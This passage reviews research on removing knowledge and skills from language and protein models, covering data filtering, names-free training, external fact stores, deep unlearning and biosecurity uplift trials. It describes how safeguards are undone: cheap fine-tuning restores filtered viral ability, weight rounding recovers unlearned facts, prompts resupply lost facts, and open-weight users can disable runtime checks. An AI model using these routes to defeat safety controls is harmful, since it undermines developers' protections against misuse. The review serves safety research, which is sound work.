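Spanish and Lisp are at least partly skills, and gradient routing removed them in much the same way as it removed virology. Protein models offer an even clearer example of a learned skill, because their training data contain no sentences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by predicting the ones that researchers have hidden.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, withholding viral proteins from some of them. They then tested how well all the models could fill in new viral sequences. They also had the models predict how a mutation would affect a protein, and compared the predictions with laboratory results. The training data did not include the effects of mutations,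 so the models had to infer them from patterns in the sequences.

Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral sequences but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. It also reduced how much larger models improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The researchers scored these predictions by how closely their order matched the laboratory results, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

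Some of the ability to make predictions about viruses survived because the models could also learn it from other proteins. In the two largest models, filtering did less harm to predictions of whether a mutation would destabilize a viral protein than to predictions of how it would affect the virus's fitness. All proteins have to hold their shape, so a model can presumably learn about stability from any of them, while fitness depends more on the particular virus.

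Further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised the largest filtered model's score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved, and its final score was 0.091 higher than the filtered model's.

The damage was uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's decline in filling in viral sequences. The unfiltered model had predicted this family best, so its score had the furthest to fall. Predictions about mutations in influenza and related viruses barely changed. When the researchers withheld only some groups of viruses, the decline was largely limited to those groups, which suggests that much of the models' knowledge of each family came from that family's own proteins.

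Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost ability. It brought even the largest model back to the unfiltered level for less than $80 of computing time, though that model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The cost rose with the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

Getting suitable training data may be a greater obstacle than computing time. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's papers and questions, which contain nothing especially dangerous, cost more than $200,000 to put together. They expect truly hazardous material to be harder to collect.

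## How well does a model with few facts reason?

Filtering out one subject leaves a model with its facts about everything else. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, training models on text with almost no names of people, places, organisations or events. The models could answer hardly any factual questions from memory, but they did better than ordinary models of the same size at reading supplied passages and on tests of common sense. These tests require fairly simple reasoning, and missing facts did more harm on some tasks in other experiments.

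### Training without names

Cohen and colleagues used an existing program to find the names in the training text, then replaced each one with a placeholder such as PERSON74. A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in the next document. A model can learn from "PERSON74 was born in" that a place or date usually follows, but it can't build up knowledge of a particular person. When someone uses the model, a program makes the same replacements in the question and any passage supplied with it, then puts the real names back into the answer.

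The researchers trained models with 135 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 20 billion tokens. For each one, they also trained an ordinary model on the same text with the names left in. They then fine-tuned every model on practice questions for each test because the pretraining was short. These are the scores of the models with 1.7 billion weights and the most training.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
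|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, closed-book | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Questions about encyclopedia articles, closed-book | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| Simple facts, open-book | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| Questions about encyclopedia articles, open-book | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Checking claims against evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Everyday common sense (guessing scores 20) | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several steps (guessing scores 50) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
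| Physical common sense (guessing scores 50) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

Cohen and colleagues report that a model from a smaller training run averaged 2.9 per cent on closed-book questions, whether the questions kept their real names or used placeholders. The score with real names suggests that the model lacks the facts. The score with placeholders would mean little by itself, since nobody can know where PERSON74 was born.

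Replacing only some of the names was much less effective. Replacing half of the names that the program found with placeholders gave a closed-book average of 20.9 per cent, and replacing three-quarters gave 9.0, compared with 34.1 for the ordinary model. Training an ordinary model further on text without names lowered its average only to 28.5, which fits the evidence that facts are easier to keep out of a model than to remove.

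The model trained without names may do better on open-book tasks partly because it has fewer memories that compete with the evidence. In one example, the models had to judge the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, using evidence that neither supported nor refuted it. The ordinary model answered "false", while the model trained without names correctly answered that there wasn't enough information.

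The placeholders may also have helped directly, because they mark every name in a passage and show its type, such as person or place. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced names in the training text with random names of the same type, which also scrambles the facts. This raised the score on questions answered from retrieved passages only from 35.7 to 38.1, compared with 44.9 for placeholders. On the claim-checking test, the score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when the claims and evidence kept their real names, but it was still above the ordinary models' scores of 83 to 88.

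### What the method leaves in

"Knowledgeless" is an exaggeration, because the training text still contained ordinary words, numbers and dates, so the models could learn what a hospital is or how people show agreement. The program also missed about 13 per cent of names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without naming him. The models are more like LSJ, who kept the meanings of words but could name almost no painters, than like people with semantic dementia.

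The models also kept their language skills. On a set of seven language tests, a model with 1 billion weights averaged 65.8 per cent when trained without names and 64.4 when trained with them. The version trained without names did slightly worse at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, scoring 58.8 against 61.2.

The gains in common sense are harder to explain, because questions about everyday life contain few names. Some correct answers can't have come from reasoning. One question was whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water, but the program misclassified "microwave" as a brand name and replaced it with PRODUCT195. The model correctly answered "no", although the question no longer identified the product. The reported scores on the everyday common-sense test also conflict, with 69.2 in one comparison and at most 48.3 in the main results.

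None of these tests covered advanced mathematics or programming, and the experiment used 20 billion training tokens, while leading models use trillions. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to read and draw simple conclusions without learning facts about named things. It does not show whether a model could learn harder reasoning the same way.

### The same world with different names

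*SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) took models that had already learned to reason from ordinary text and tested them in a world where the facts they remembered were useless.

The researchers started with 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gave every named thing a new name of the same type. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also shifted all dates by the same number of years. A language model then wrote about 6,300 linked pages describing this world, using the invented names so that it couldn't add facts it remembered. Afterward, the researchers made a second copy with the real names restored.

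Each question also exists in two versions. One asks who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. To answer it, a model must find that Reynolds was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver. In the invented version, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, named after Altheon Metronis. Both versions require the same steps, and both allow the model to use general knowledge, such as what a city is. Only the real version lets it use remembered facts about particular people and places. The contribution of those facts is the knowledge advantage gap:

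gap = score with real names − score with invented names.

Gu and colleagues measured this gap in six models on 1,200 questions that each combined two to four facts. They also gave the models 1,000 navigation tasks, in which a model has to follow links from one page to another in at most 30 steps. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The question scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, and the navigation scores are success rates.

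| Task and help given | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Questions, one search for documents | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Questions, searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Questions, the right documents supplied among others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Navigation, links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Navigation, links and page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

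When given the right documents, GPT-5-mini did as well in the invented world as in the real one. The other models with reported scores on this test did 5 to 10 points better in the invented world. Gu and colleagues think remembered facts distracted these models from the text. This supports the similar explanation for the models trained without names, and placeholders can't have caused the difference here.

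Knowing facts became an advantage again when the model had to find the documents itself. A single search found 56 per cent of the documents needed for questions about the real world, but only 45 per cent for questions about the invented one. A model that knows where Reynolds was born can look for a page about Vancouver straight away, but otherwise it must find his birthplace first. Searching again after each reasoning step lets the model use the birthplace once it has found it, which helps explain why repeated searching narrowed the gap.

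Models also used remembered facts as shortcuts in the navigation task. When GPT-5-mini was given only links with real names, 48 per cent of its reasoning steps mentioned something that hadn't appeared on any page it had visited. On the way to a page about Brussels, for example, a model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so the Ghent page probably linked to pages about Brussels. Adding page text raised the success rate by 11 points in the invented world and by less than 2 in the real one, but success remained lower in the invented world. A model with few facts can therefore read as well as one with many, but it has more trouble choosing which pages to open.

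Cohen and colleagues found no such weakness in their models, even when the models wrote their own search queries. But many of their questions named the thing to look up, so a single search was often enough.

### Quick answers and reasoned answers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning without changing the facts. They asked 15 models the same multiple-choice questions twice, first demanding an immediate answer and then asking the model to reason. They treated accuracy on the immediate answers as knowledge and any improvement as the contribution of reasoning:

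reasoning gain = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled,

with both terms given as a share of all questions. Qwen 7B, for example, got 67.8 per cent right immediately. Reasoning corrected answers to 11.8 per cent of the questions and spoiled answers to 7.7 per cent, for a net gain of about 4 points.

Reasoning raised scores across the models by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It lowered them by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. If a model has never learned when a treaty was signed, further reasoning is unlikely to supply the date and may replace a correct guess with a wrong one.

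The method doesn't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. A model can add numbers without writing out steps, as Llama 3.1 8B does, so some of its immediate answers in mathematics come from calculation. Reasoning can also help a model recall facts, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures are better evidence of which subjects benefit from written reasoning than of how much knowledge each subject requires.

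Larger models improved mainly in their immediate answers. From Qwen's 1.5-billion-weight model to its 32-billion-weight one, immediate accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from reasoning rose by only 5.4 points, partly because the larger model had fewer wrong answers to correct. But if much of a model's size does go towards storing facts, a smaller network with its facts stored elsewhere might reason as well as a larger one.

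### Keeping facts in a separate store

The most direct design stores facts in a database outside the model. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) extracts facts about named things from the training text, puts them in a database and inserts lookup requests where the facts appeared. The model learns to look up a birthplace, for example, instead of memorising it. An engineer can change or delete a fact by editing its database entry.

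Other designs store facts in weights that are separate from the main network. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a model has a four-level bank of weights, from which it fetches a few blocks suited to the text it is reading. Each level has 16 times as many blocks as the one before. If every block held 1 million weights, the bank would hold about 70 billion, but the model would use only 4 million of them at a time. Blocks at the deepest level change only when the model trains on closely related text, so other material is less likely to overwrite the rare facts they hold. Performance rose steadily as the bank grew.

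Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced Engram, the kind of memory that EngramEdit modifies. It uses the last two or three tokens of the text to look up a stored vector **v** in a large table. The main network then decides how much of **v** to add to its own vector **h**. In simplified form,

new **h** = **h** + α**v**,

where α is between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 if the stored vector doesn't fit the context. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes Engram layers.

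Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 27 billion weights each and the same amount of training. Both were mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative MLPs and use only a few for each token. In the Engram model, a table of 5.7 billion weights replaced some of these MLPs.

| Per cent correct | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, closed-book | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about mostly obscure things, closed-book | 19.2 | 19.4 |
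| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The lookup table improved results on reasoning problems more than on trivia, though one might expect it to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that storing common phrases in the table frees the main network's early layers for other work. When an ordinary model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", its vector at "Wales" first represents the country, then a royal title, and only by about the sixth layer Diana herself. The vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model, which has the table, were most like those in about layer 12 of the model without it.

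However, the table can't take over the reasoning. Models did best with about a fifth to a quarter of their spare weights in the table, and got worse when the table replaced too many of the MLPs. Engram also doesn't produce a model with few facts, because the main network can still learn them.

### Looking up procedures

An external store can also hold know-how. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) built a system called Reasoning Memory from published records of models solving problems in mathematics, science and programming. A language model broke each record into smaller questions and wrote a short procedure for answering each one, leaving out the specifics of the original calculation. This produced 32 million pairs of questions and procedures.

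When a model starts a new problem, the system prompts it to describe a similar, more basic problem. The system then finds stored questions that match the description and inserts one of their procedures into the model's reasoning as a hint. The model makes several attempts with different procedures, and the system favours shorter attempts because long reasoning often indicates uncertainty.

In tests of three models on six sets of problems, looking up procedures raised average accuracy by 19.5 per cent of its original value. Some of the improvement came from making up to 30 attempts and choosing among them. The gain was 8.9 per cent over a method that did the same without looking anything up. The effect varied widely. On one set of competition mathematics problems, OpenThinker3-7B scored 52.8 per cent with repeated attempts alone and 67.9 per cent when the procedures were added, while Qwen3-32B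 gained nothing on science questions.

Procedures also helped more than ordinary documents, which often made the models worse. Procedures taken only from programming problems improved mathematics scores more than those taken only from mathematics, perhaps because both fields involve breaking down a problem and checking each case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of knowledge overlap, since a procedure may include a theorem or formula along with instructions for using it.

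Reasoning Memory gives a model procedures, much like the maxims of Ryle's stupid chess player, and helps it choose among them. The model still has to describe its problem well, adapt the procedure and carry out each step. All three models had at least 7 billion weights and had already learned to reason, so a weaker model might gain as little from the procedures as the chess player did from his maxims.

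## Can a skilled model work out the facts it has lost?

A model that can still reason may be able to use the facts it has left to work out some that a developer removed. The better it reasons, the more of the removed facts it can recover, so preserving its reasoning could undo the removal.

### When kept facts imply a lost one

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an invented family. A developer removes from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, it can work out the removed fact. The answer isn't certain, because Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, but a probable answer may be enough for the person asking.

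Let *K* be the facts the model keeps, *F* the facts removed and *S* the inferences it can make. Let *D*_S(*K*) be *K* together with everything the model can derive from it using *S*, in any number of steps. The removal succeeds only if

*F* ∩ *D*_S(*K*) = ∅,

meaning that none of the removed facts can be derived from the kept ones. Wu and colleagues call unlearning "deep" if it meets this condition and "superficial" if it removes only the target. Adding to *K* or *S* can only make *D*_S(*K*) larger. A removal that works on a weak model may therefore fail on a stronger one that has lost exactly the same facts.

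It can be hard to see which other facts the developer has to remove. If the developer also removes the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier, a model that knows Wyatt has a sister, Ada, and that her father is Xavier can still infer who Wyatt's father is, and from that who his mother is. Removing Camila's marriage to Xavier would block both routes to his mother's identity, but the model would lose a fact nobody wanted it to forget.

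If the model makes mistakes, there is less risk that it will recover a lost fact through a long derivation. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes five steps correctly in 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of attempts, and 20 steps in only 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the figures are 95 and 82 per cent, so a modest gain in reliability makes much longer derivations practical. Repeated attempts also help if someone can check the result. With three independent attempts at the five-step derivation, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one is correct.

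### How many facts have to go?

Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then used four unlearning methods to try to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. To stop a model from inferring a relationship through their 48 rules, they sometimes had to remove more than ten facts. On average, no method could remove at least 80 per cent of the facts that had to go and also keep at least 80 per cent of the others. Unlearning damaged other family relationships more than birthplaces and jobs. The largest model had only 8 billion weights.

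Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied larger models and facts from the Harry Potter books that the models already knew. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents. The researchers' method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that lead from Ron to Ginny, and a second model checks which chains support the conclusion. DUMIC then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and computes a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it has found.

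The table shows results for 100 target facts with the unlearning method NPO. The first column of numbers measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, where 100 means every chain had lost at least one fact.

| Model and facts unlearned | Chains weakened, % | Answers about nearby facts unchanged, % | Reasoning score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 79 | 89 | 90 |
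| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and all supporting facts | 97 | 65 | 88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and minimum cut | 93 | 78 | 88 |
| Gemma 4 31B, none | 0 | 100 | 81 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 57 | 90 | 75 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and all supporting facts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and minimum cut | 70 | 90 | 71 |

The minimum cut left many nearby facts intact. Removing all the supporting facts ruined Gemma's reasoning score, but its MMLU score fell only from 76 to 73 per cent. MMLU only requires choosing among four options, so the unlearning may have destroyed the model's ability to write a coherent answer rather than its ability to reason.

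In Qwen, unlearning the targets alone had already weakened most of the chains. Unlearning tends to damage neighbouring facts, which makes lost facts harder to re-derive than the formula suggests. The researchers also tested the supporting facts one at a time, without checking whether the models could combine them. A model may know who two people's parents are and still fail to conclude that the two are siblings, just as edited models often failed to combine facts.

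DUMIC can cut only the chains it finds. When it searched using only the model's written answers, it found supporting chains for 76 per cent of the targets in Gemma. When it also read names from the model's intermediate activations, this rose to 93 per cent. The method became less effective with more targets. In Qwen, the average score for weakened chains fell from 99 per cent for 50 targets to 73 per cent for 200.

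### Questions that use a fact without asking for it

A removed fact can also leak through a question that depends on it but doesn't mention it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote such questions in six logical forms and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. A chain question, for example, asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. An elimination question rules out some of the candidates and asks for the one that remains. They measured forgetting as

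1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before),

so 100 per cent means that the model can no longer answer any of the questions, and 0 means that nothing has changed.

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. With gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that subtracts a change in weights, forgetting on direct questions ranged from 18 to 72 per cent across the three models. On elimination questions it was only 5 to 35 per cent. Chain questions revealed more than direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method, and less in the other eight.

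Most of these leaks are not derivations like the one in the family example. Working out Louis Joseph's continent requires knowing that he was French, so a correct answer suggests that the model still has this fact or separately remembers that he was European. Elimination questions may also give away part of the answer by listing the candidates.

Another of the benchmark's tests suggests that much of the knowledge was still stored, and so still part of *K* in the formula. Qian and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer digits, which adds no information but can wipe out small changes made by unlearning. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, this restored 86 per cent of the direct answers lost through gradient ascent and 89 per cent of the multi-step ones.

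Stronger forgetting often damaged reasoning. In one set of tests on the Llama model, a method that makes the model unsure how to begin its answer achieved 93 per cent forgetting but halved the model's score on a broad test of reasoning. Another method, RMU, kept 99 per cent of the reasoning score but removed little of the target knowledge.

### What written reasoning gives away

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so a supposedly lost fact can appear in the steps even if the final answer is wrong. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used RMU to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP from two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion weights. Both then got about 31 per cent of the final answers right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But a grader model found leaks in the written reasoning in 19.7 per cent of cases for the smaller model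 and 31.2 per cent for the larger one. It counted as a leak any reasoning that supported the right answer, ruled out a wrong one or added relevant knowledge, so some leaks may have been of little use.

Discouraging the smaller model from reasoning barely helped. The researchers tried starting its response with an empty reasoning section and penalising words such as "wait" and "but" during unlearning. Each method lowered the share of leaks by less than one percentage point.

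Their own method, R²MU, also applies RMU to the model's written reasoning about the forget set, and uses worked solutions to maths problems as extra material to retain. The table shows the share of reasoning that leaked and the average score on two maths tests and one science test.

| Per cent | Leaks, smaller model | Maths and science, smaller model | Leaks, larger model | Maths and science, larger model |
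|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 72.5 | 52.7 | 86.5 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 48.9 |
| R²MU without the maths solutions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| R²MU | 1.0 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 63.0 |

Without the maths solutions, disrupting the models' reasoning about the forgotten subjects also destroyed most or all of their ability to solve maths and science problems. The models seem to reason about different subjects in much the same way, so a method that disrupts reasoning about one subject has to deliberately protect reasoning about the others. Even full R²MU removed some of the models' general knowledge, lowering their MMLU scores by 5 to 7 points.

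*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) found another drawback of R²MU by testing it on models that had learned about invented authors and then unlearned some of them. The 8-billion-weight model's reasoning broke down on at least 95 per cent of questions about the forgotten authors, typically into repetition that never reached an answer. The grader in the earlier study treated irrelevant content as successful forgetting, so it could have scored such a breakdown as a success. R²MU can therefore preserve mathematical reasoning yet leave a model unable to reason about the forgotten subject, even enough to say that it doesn't know.

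REDaCT leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes as the model writes. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for facts from the forget set. At the first leak, REDaCT deletes that sentence and everything after it, then inserts a vector trained to steer the model towards an "I don't know" response. No final answer revealed these facts, and the score for keeping them out of the reasoning was at least 0.977 out of 1. The method also worked on most indirect questions about the forgotten authors.

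Maccoby and Wang didn't test mathematics. On other authors and general facts, the model's overall score with REDaCT was between 0.771 and 0.786, compared with 0.787 originally and less than 0.6 after R²MU. The classifier raised no false alarms in a test on authors the model was meant to remember, so REDaCT should not affect most other reasoning. But it only stops the model from stating the facts, which are still in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier.

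### Facts supplied in the prompt

A user can also tell the model what it has lost. If *P* is the set of facts in the prompt, the condition becomes

*F* ∩ *D*_S(*K* ∪ *P*) = ∅,

and the developer doesn't choose *P*. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate the problem with a model that has forgotten tigers but still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean. A user can describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but it would also spoil the model's knowledge of zebras.

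Shumailov and colleagues point out that the same is true of a model that never read about tigers, so even perfect unlearning would not prevent it. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer from a supplied passage, so O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on a chosen subject. The models then resisted answering even when given the passage. This takes away the ability to read about the subject as well as facts about it. All the defences failed when the researchers combined further training on the withheld subject with a supplied passage.

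O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long technical text, which the user may need the model's help to understand and apply. They also see an advantage in models that can use supplied facts, because a company could keep sensitive information in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

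### Is removal still worthwhile?

Roland and colleagues developed GRAM, a method of confining a subject to removable modules. A reader of their online summary asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually and re-derive any missing knowledge. One of the researchers replied that the question applied equally to data filtering, and that both methods would still be useful. A model without virology might have to read millions of tokens about it in the prompt, which a model trained on the subject would not need to do. A developer that hosts the model can also monitor the prompt and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions.

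Having to rederive lost facts deters casual users more than a determined group, which would need to do a long derivation only once because it could save the result and put it in later prompts. Monitoring works best when the user has to supply text that is recognisably about the dangerous subject. If the model works from facts it has kept, the prompt may look harmless, and the developer would have to monitor the written reasoning instead, as REDaCT does. Shumailov and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict what a model could infer from a set of harmless facts.

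The reply covered only material in the prompt, not continual learning. A model that updates its weights as it is used could read the missing material once and remember it. The developer of a hosted model could filter those updates too, but would have to do so for as long as the model was in use.

A model can't re-derive some facts, however well it reasons, because nothing it has kept determines them. These include the birth years of invented people and many measurements, exact sequences and settings that people found by trial and error. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that scientists often make discoveries by forming hypotheses from plausible guesses, rather than by straightforward deduction. A model could make such guesses about a missing fact, but it might need an experiment or an outside source to learn which one was right.

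Mathematics is the opposite case, because a theorem follows from axioms that the model may still know. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using this to test whether models can make discoveries. The experimenter would remove a theorem along with its "forget-closure", meaning its restatements, the intermediate results that lead to it and any other routes back to it. The model would then try to prove the theorem from permitted axioms, and a program would check the proof. The paper reports no experiments, but the proposal shows why removing a theorem gives little lasting protection. A model that can prove new theorems may be able to prove a forgotten one, unless the developer also removes so much mathematics that the model gets worse at proving theorems.

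The reply to the critic is weakest for models with openly released weights. Their developers can't monitor prompts or reasoning, and users can run as many derivations as they can afford, then train the model on the results. Removal can still protect such a model if the missing facts depend on experiments or data that are hard to obtain, because having the weights doesn't make those easier to get.

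## Can dangerous capabilities be removed and useful ones kept?

A dangerous task usually requires several things, such as facts, skills, materials and time, and a person who lacks any one of them will fail. A developer therefore only has to remove from the model one thing that the task requires and that the user can't easily get elsewhere. If useful work doesn't need that thing, the model stays almost as useful without it. A rare fact can meet all these conditions, but a general skill seldom does, because useful work depends on it too.

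### Biology and computer security

Rathi and Radford want a model that can help with biology research but not with making a biological weapon. Making a weapon requires exact facts about materials and methods, as well as practical laboratory skill. Some of those facts have little other use, so a model could lose them and still help most biologists.

Someone trying to break into a computer system mostly needs to read code, notice mistakes in it and write programs that exploit them. Facts about known flaws in common software also help, but anyone can look these up. A flaw that nobody has reported can't appear in the training text, so a model can find it only through skill. A defender needs the same skill to find the flaw first and fix it.

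*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the company's gpt-oss model, whose weights anyone can download, as dangerous as possible. They treated the two dangers differently. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, they had it practise capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These choices show where the researchers expected the danger to come from, but not what a real attacker would need.

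The difference also affects what a test can show. WMDP's multiple-choice questions can reveal that a model has lost facts about biology. But a model that fails the computer security questions may still be able to write a program that breaks into a system, since the test doesn't require it to write one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked alone on tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers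 that normally screen for dangerous content. Participants had a full laboratory but no written procedures, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely to complete the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered the chance, to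 2.6.

Models of that period did better than experts on some written tests of biology, so access to good answers wasn't enough for most novices to succeed. Like Ryle's stupid chess player, a novice can have the right instruction and still apply it badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like.

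However, the difference between facts and skills doesn't fully explain these results. The benefit was clearest in growing cells, which takes a lot of practical skill. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials, so the problem there was partly factual.

The trial had limited power to detect a benefit because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than current ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

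The trial also cannot show what removing facts would achieve, because all participants could search the web and none used a model with facts removed. If novices mainly lack practical skill, removing facts from a model may make little difference to them. It could matter more for a trained biologist who has the skill but is missing a few facts.

### Removing a skill directly

If a skill itself is dangerous, a developer could try to remove it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers usually simplify this problem by collecting texts related to the capability and making the model unlearn them. Removing a capability is still harder than unlearning particular texts, because a capability is connected to so much else.

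An early attempt used programming, a powerful skill that is safe to study. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes how deleting the neurons that matter most for programming greatly reduced a model's performance on code and hardly affected its performance on other text. (A neuron here is a single unit in a layer.)

Later work found more collateral damage. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) found that neurons in a small Gemma model that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers, so deleting them to remove programming skill could harm arithmetic.

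Li, Sun and Weng developed two methods that leave the neurons in place. The more effective one, Key Space Detection, records the vector **v** of neuron activations inside an MLP layer while the model reads examples of the unwanted skill. It then blocks any later request for which

|*v*ᵢ − μᵢ| < α σᵢ for every neuron *i*,

where μᵢ is the neuron's average activation on the examples, σᵢ is how much that activation varies, and α sets how wide a range to block. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, with α between about 15 and 20, the blocked region for school mathematics contained all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. When a request falls inside the region, the model stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

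These experiments did test skills, because the models had to write working Python programs and solve new mathematics problems. In most cases, Key Space Detection reduced performance on the targeted skill by more than 80 per cent, and on other skills and MMLU by less than 10 per cent. But it only detects requests for the skill and, as with REDaCT, anyone who has the weights can switch the check off. A request that needs programming but looks like something else might also fall outside the blocked region.

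The clear gap between mathematics and programming questions shows that a model can detect which skill a question requires, but not that the two skills use different weights. The same limit applies to the direction that separates reasoning from recall.

### Skills learned from the removed text

Removing text can also mean removing a skill the model learned from it. In *Position*, an essay on what "unlearning" should mean, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) call such a skill a derived capability, meaning an ability that probably came from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it.

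They give the example of a company that trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and later has to remove their influence. If the model only stops answering the questions in those solutions, it may still be better at mathematics because of them. In their view, real unlearning should produce a model that behaves as if the developer had retrained it without the forget set:

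*U*(θ_D, *F*) ≈ θ_{D∖F},

where *D* is all the training data, *F* the forget set, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method.

Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of new mathematics problems, and a model retrained without the disputed solutions solves 45 per cent. An unlearned model that fails every question in the forget set but still solves 60 per cent of new problems has kept the capability derived from those solutions. If the unlearned model solves only 30 per cent, the unlearning has destroyed ability that came from other data. Yoon, Jun and No therefore want researchers to test capabilities on new problems and compare the results with those of a retrained model, or with the best available substitute.

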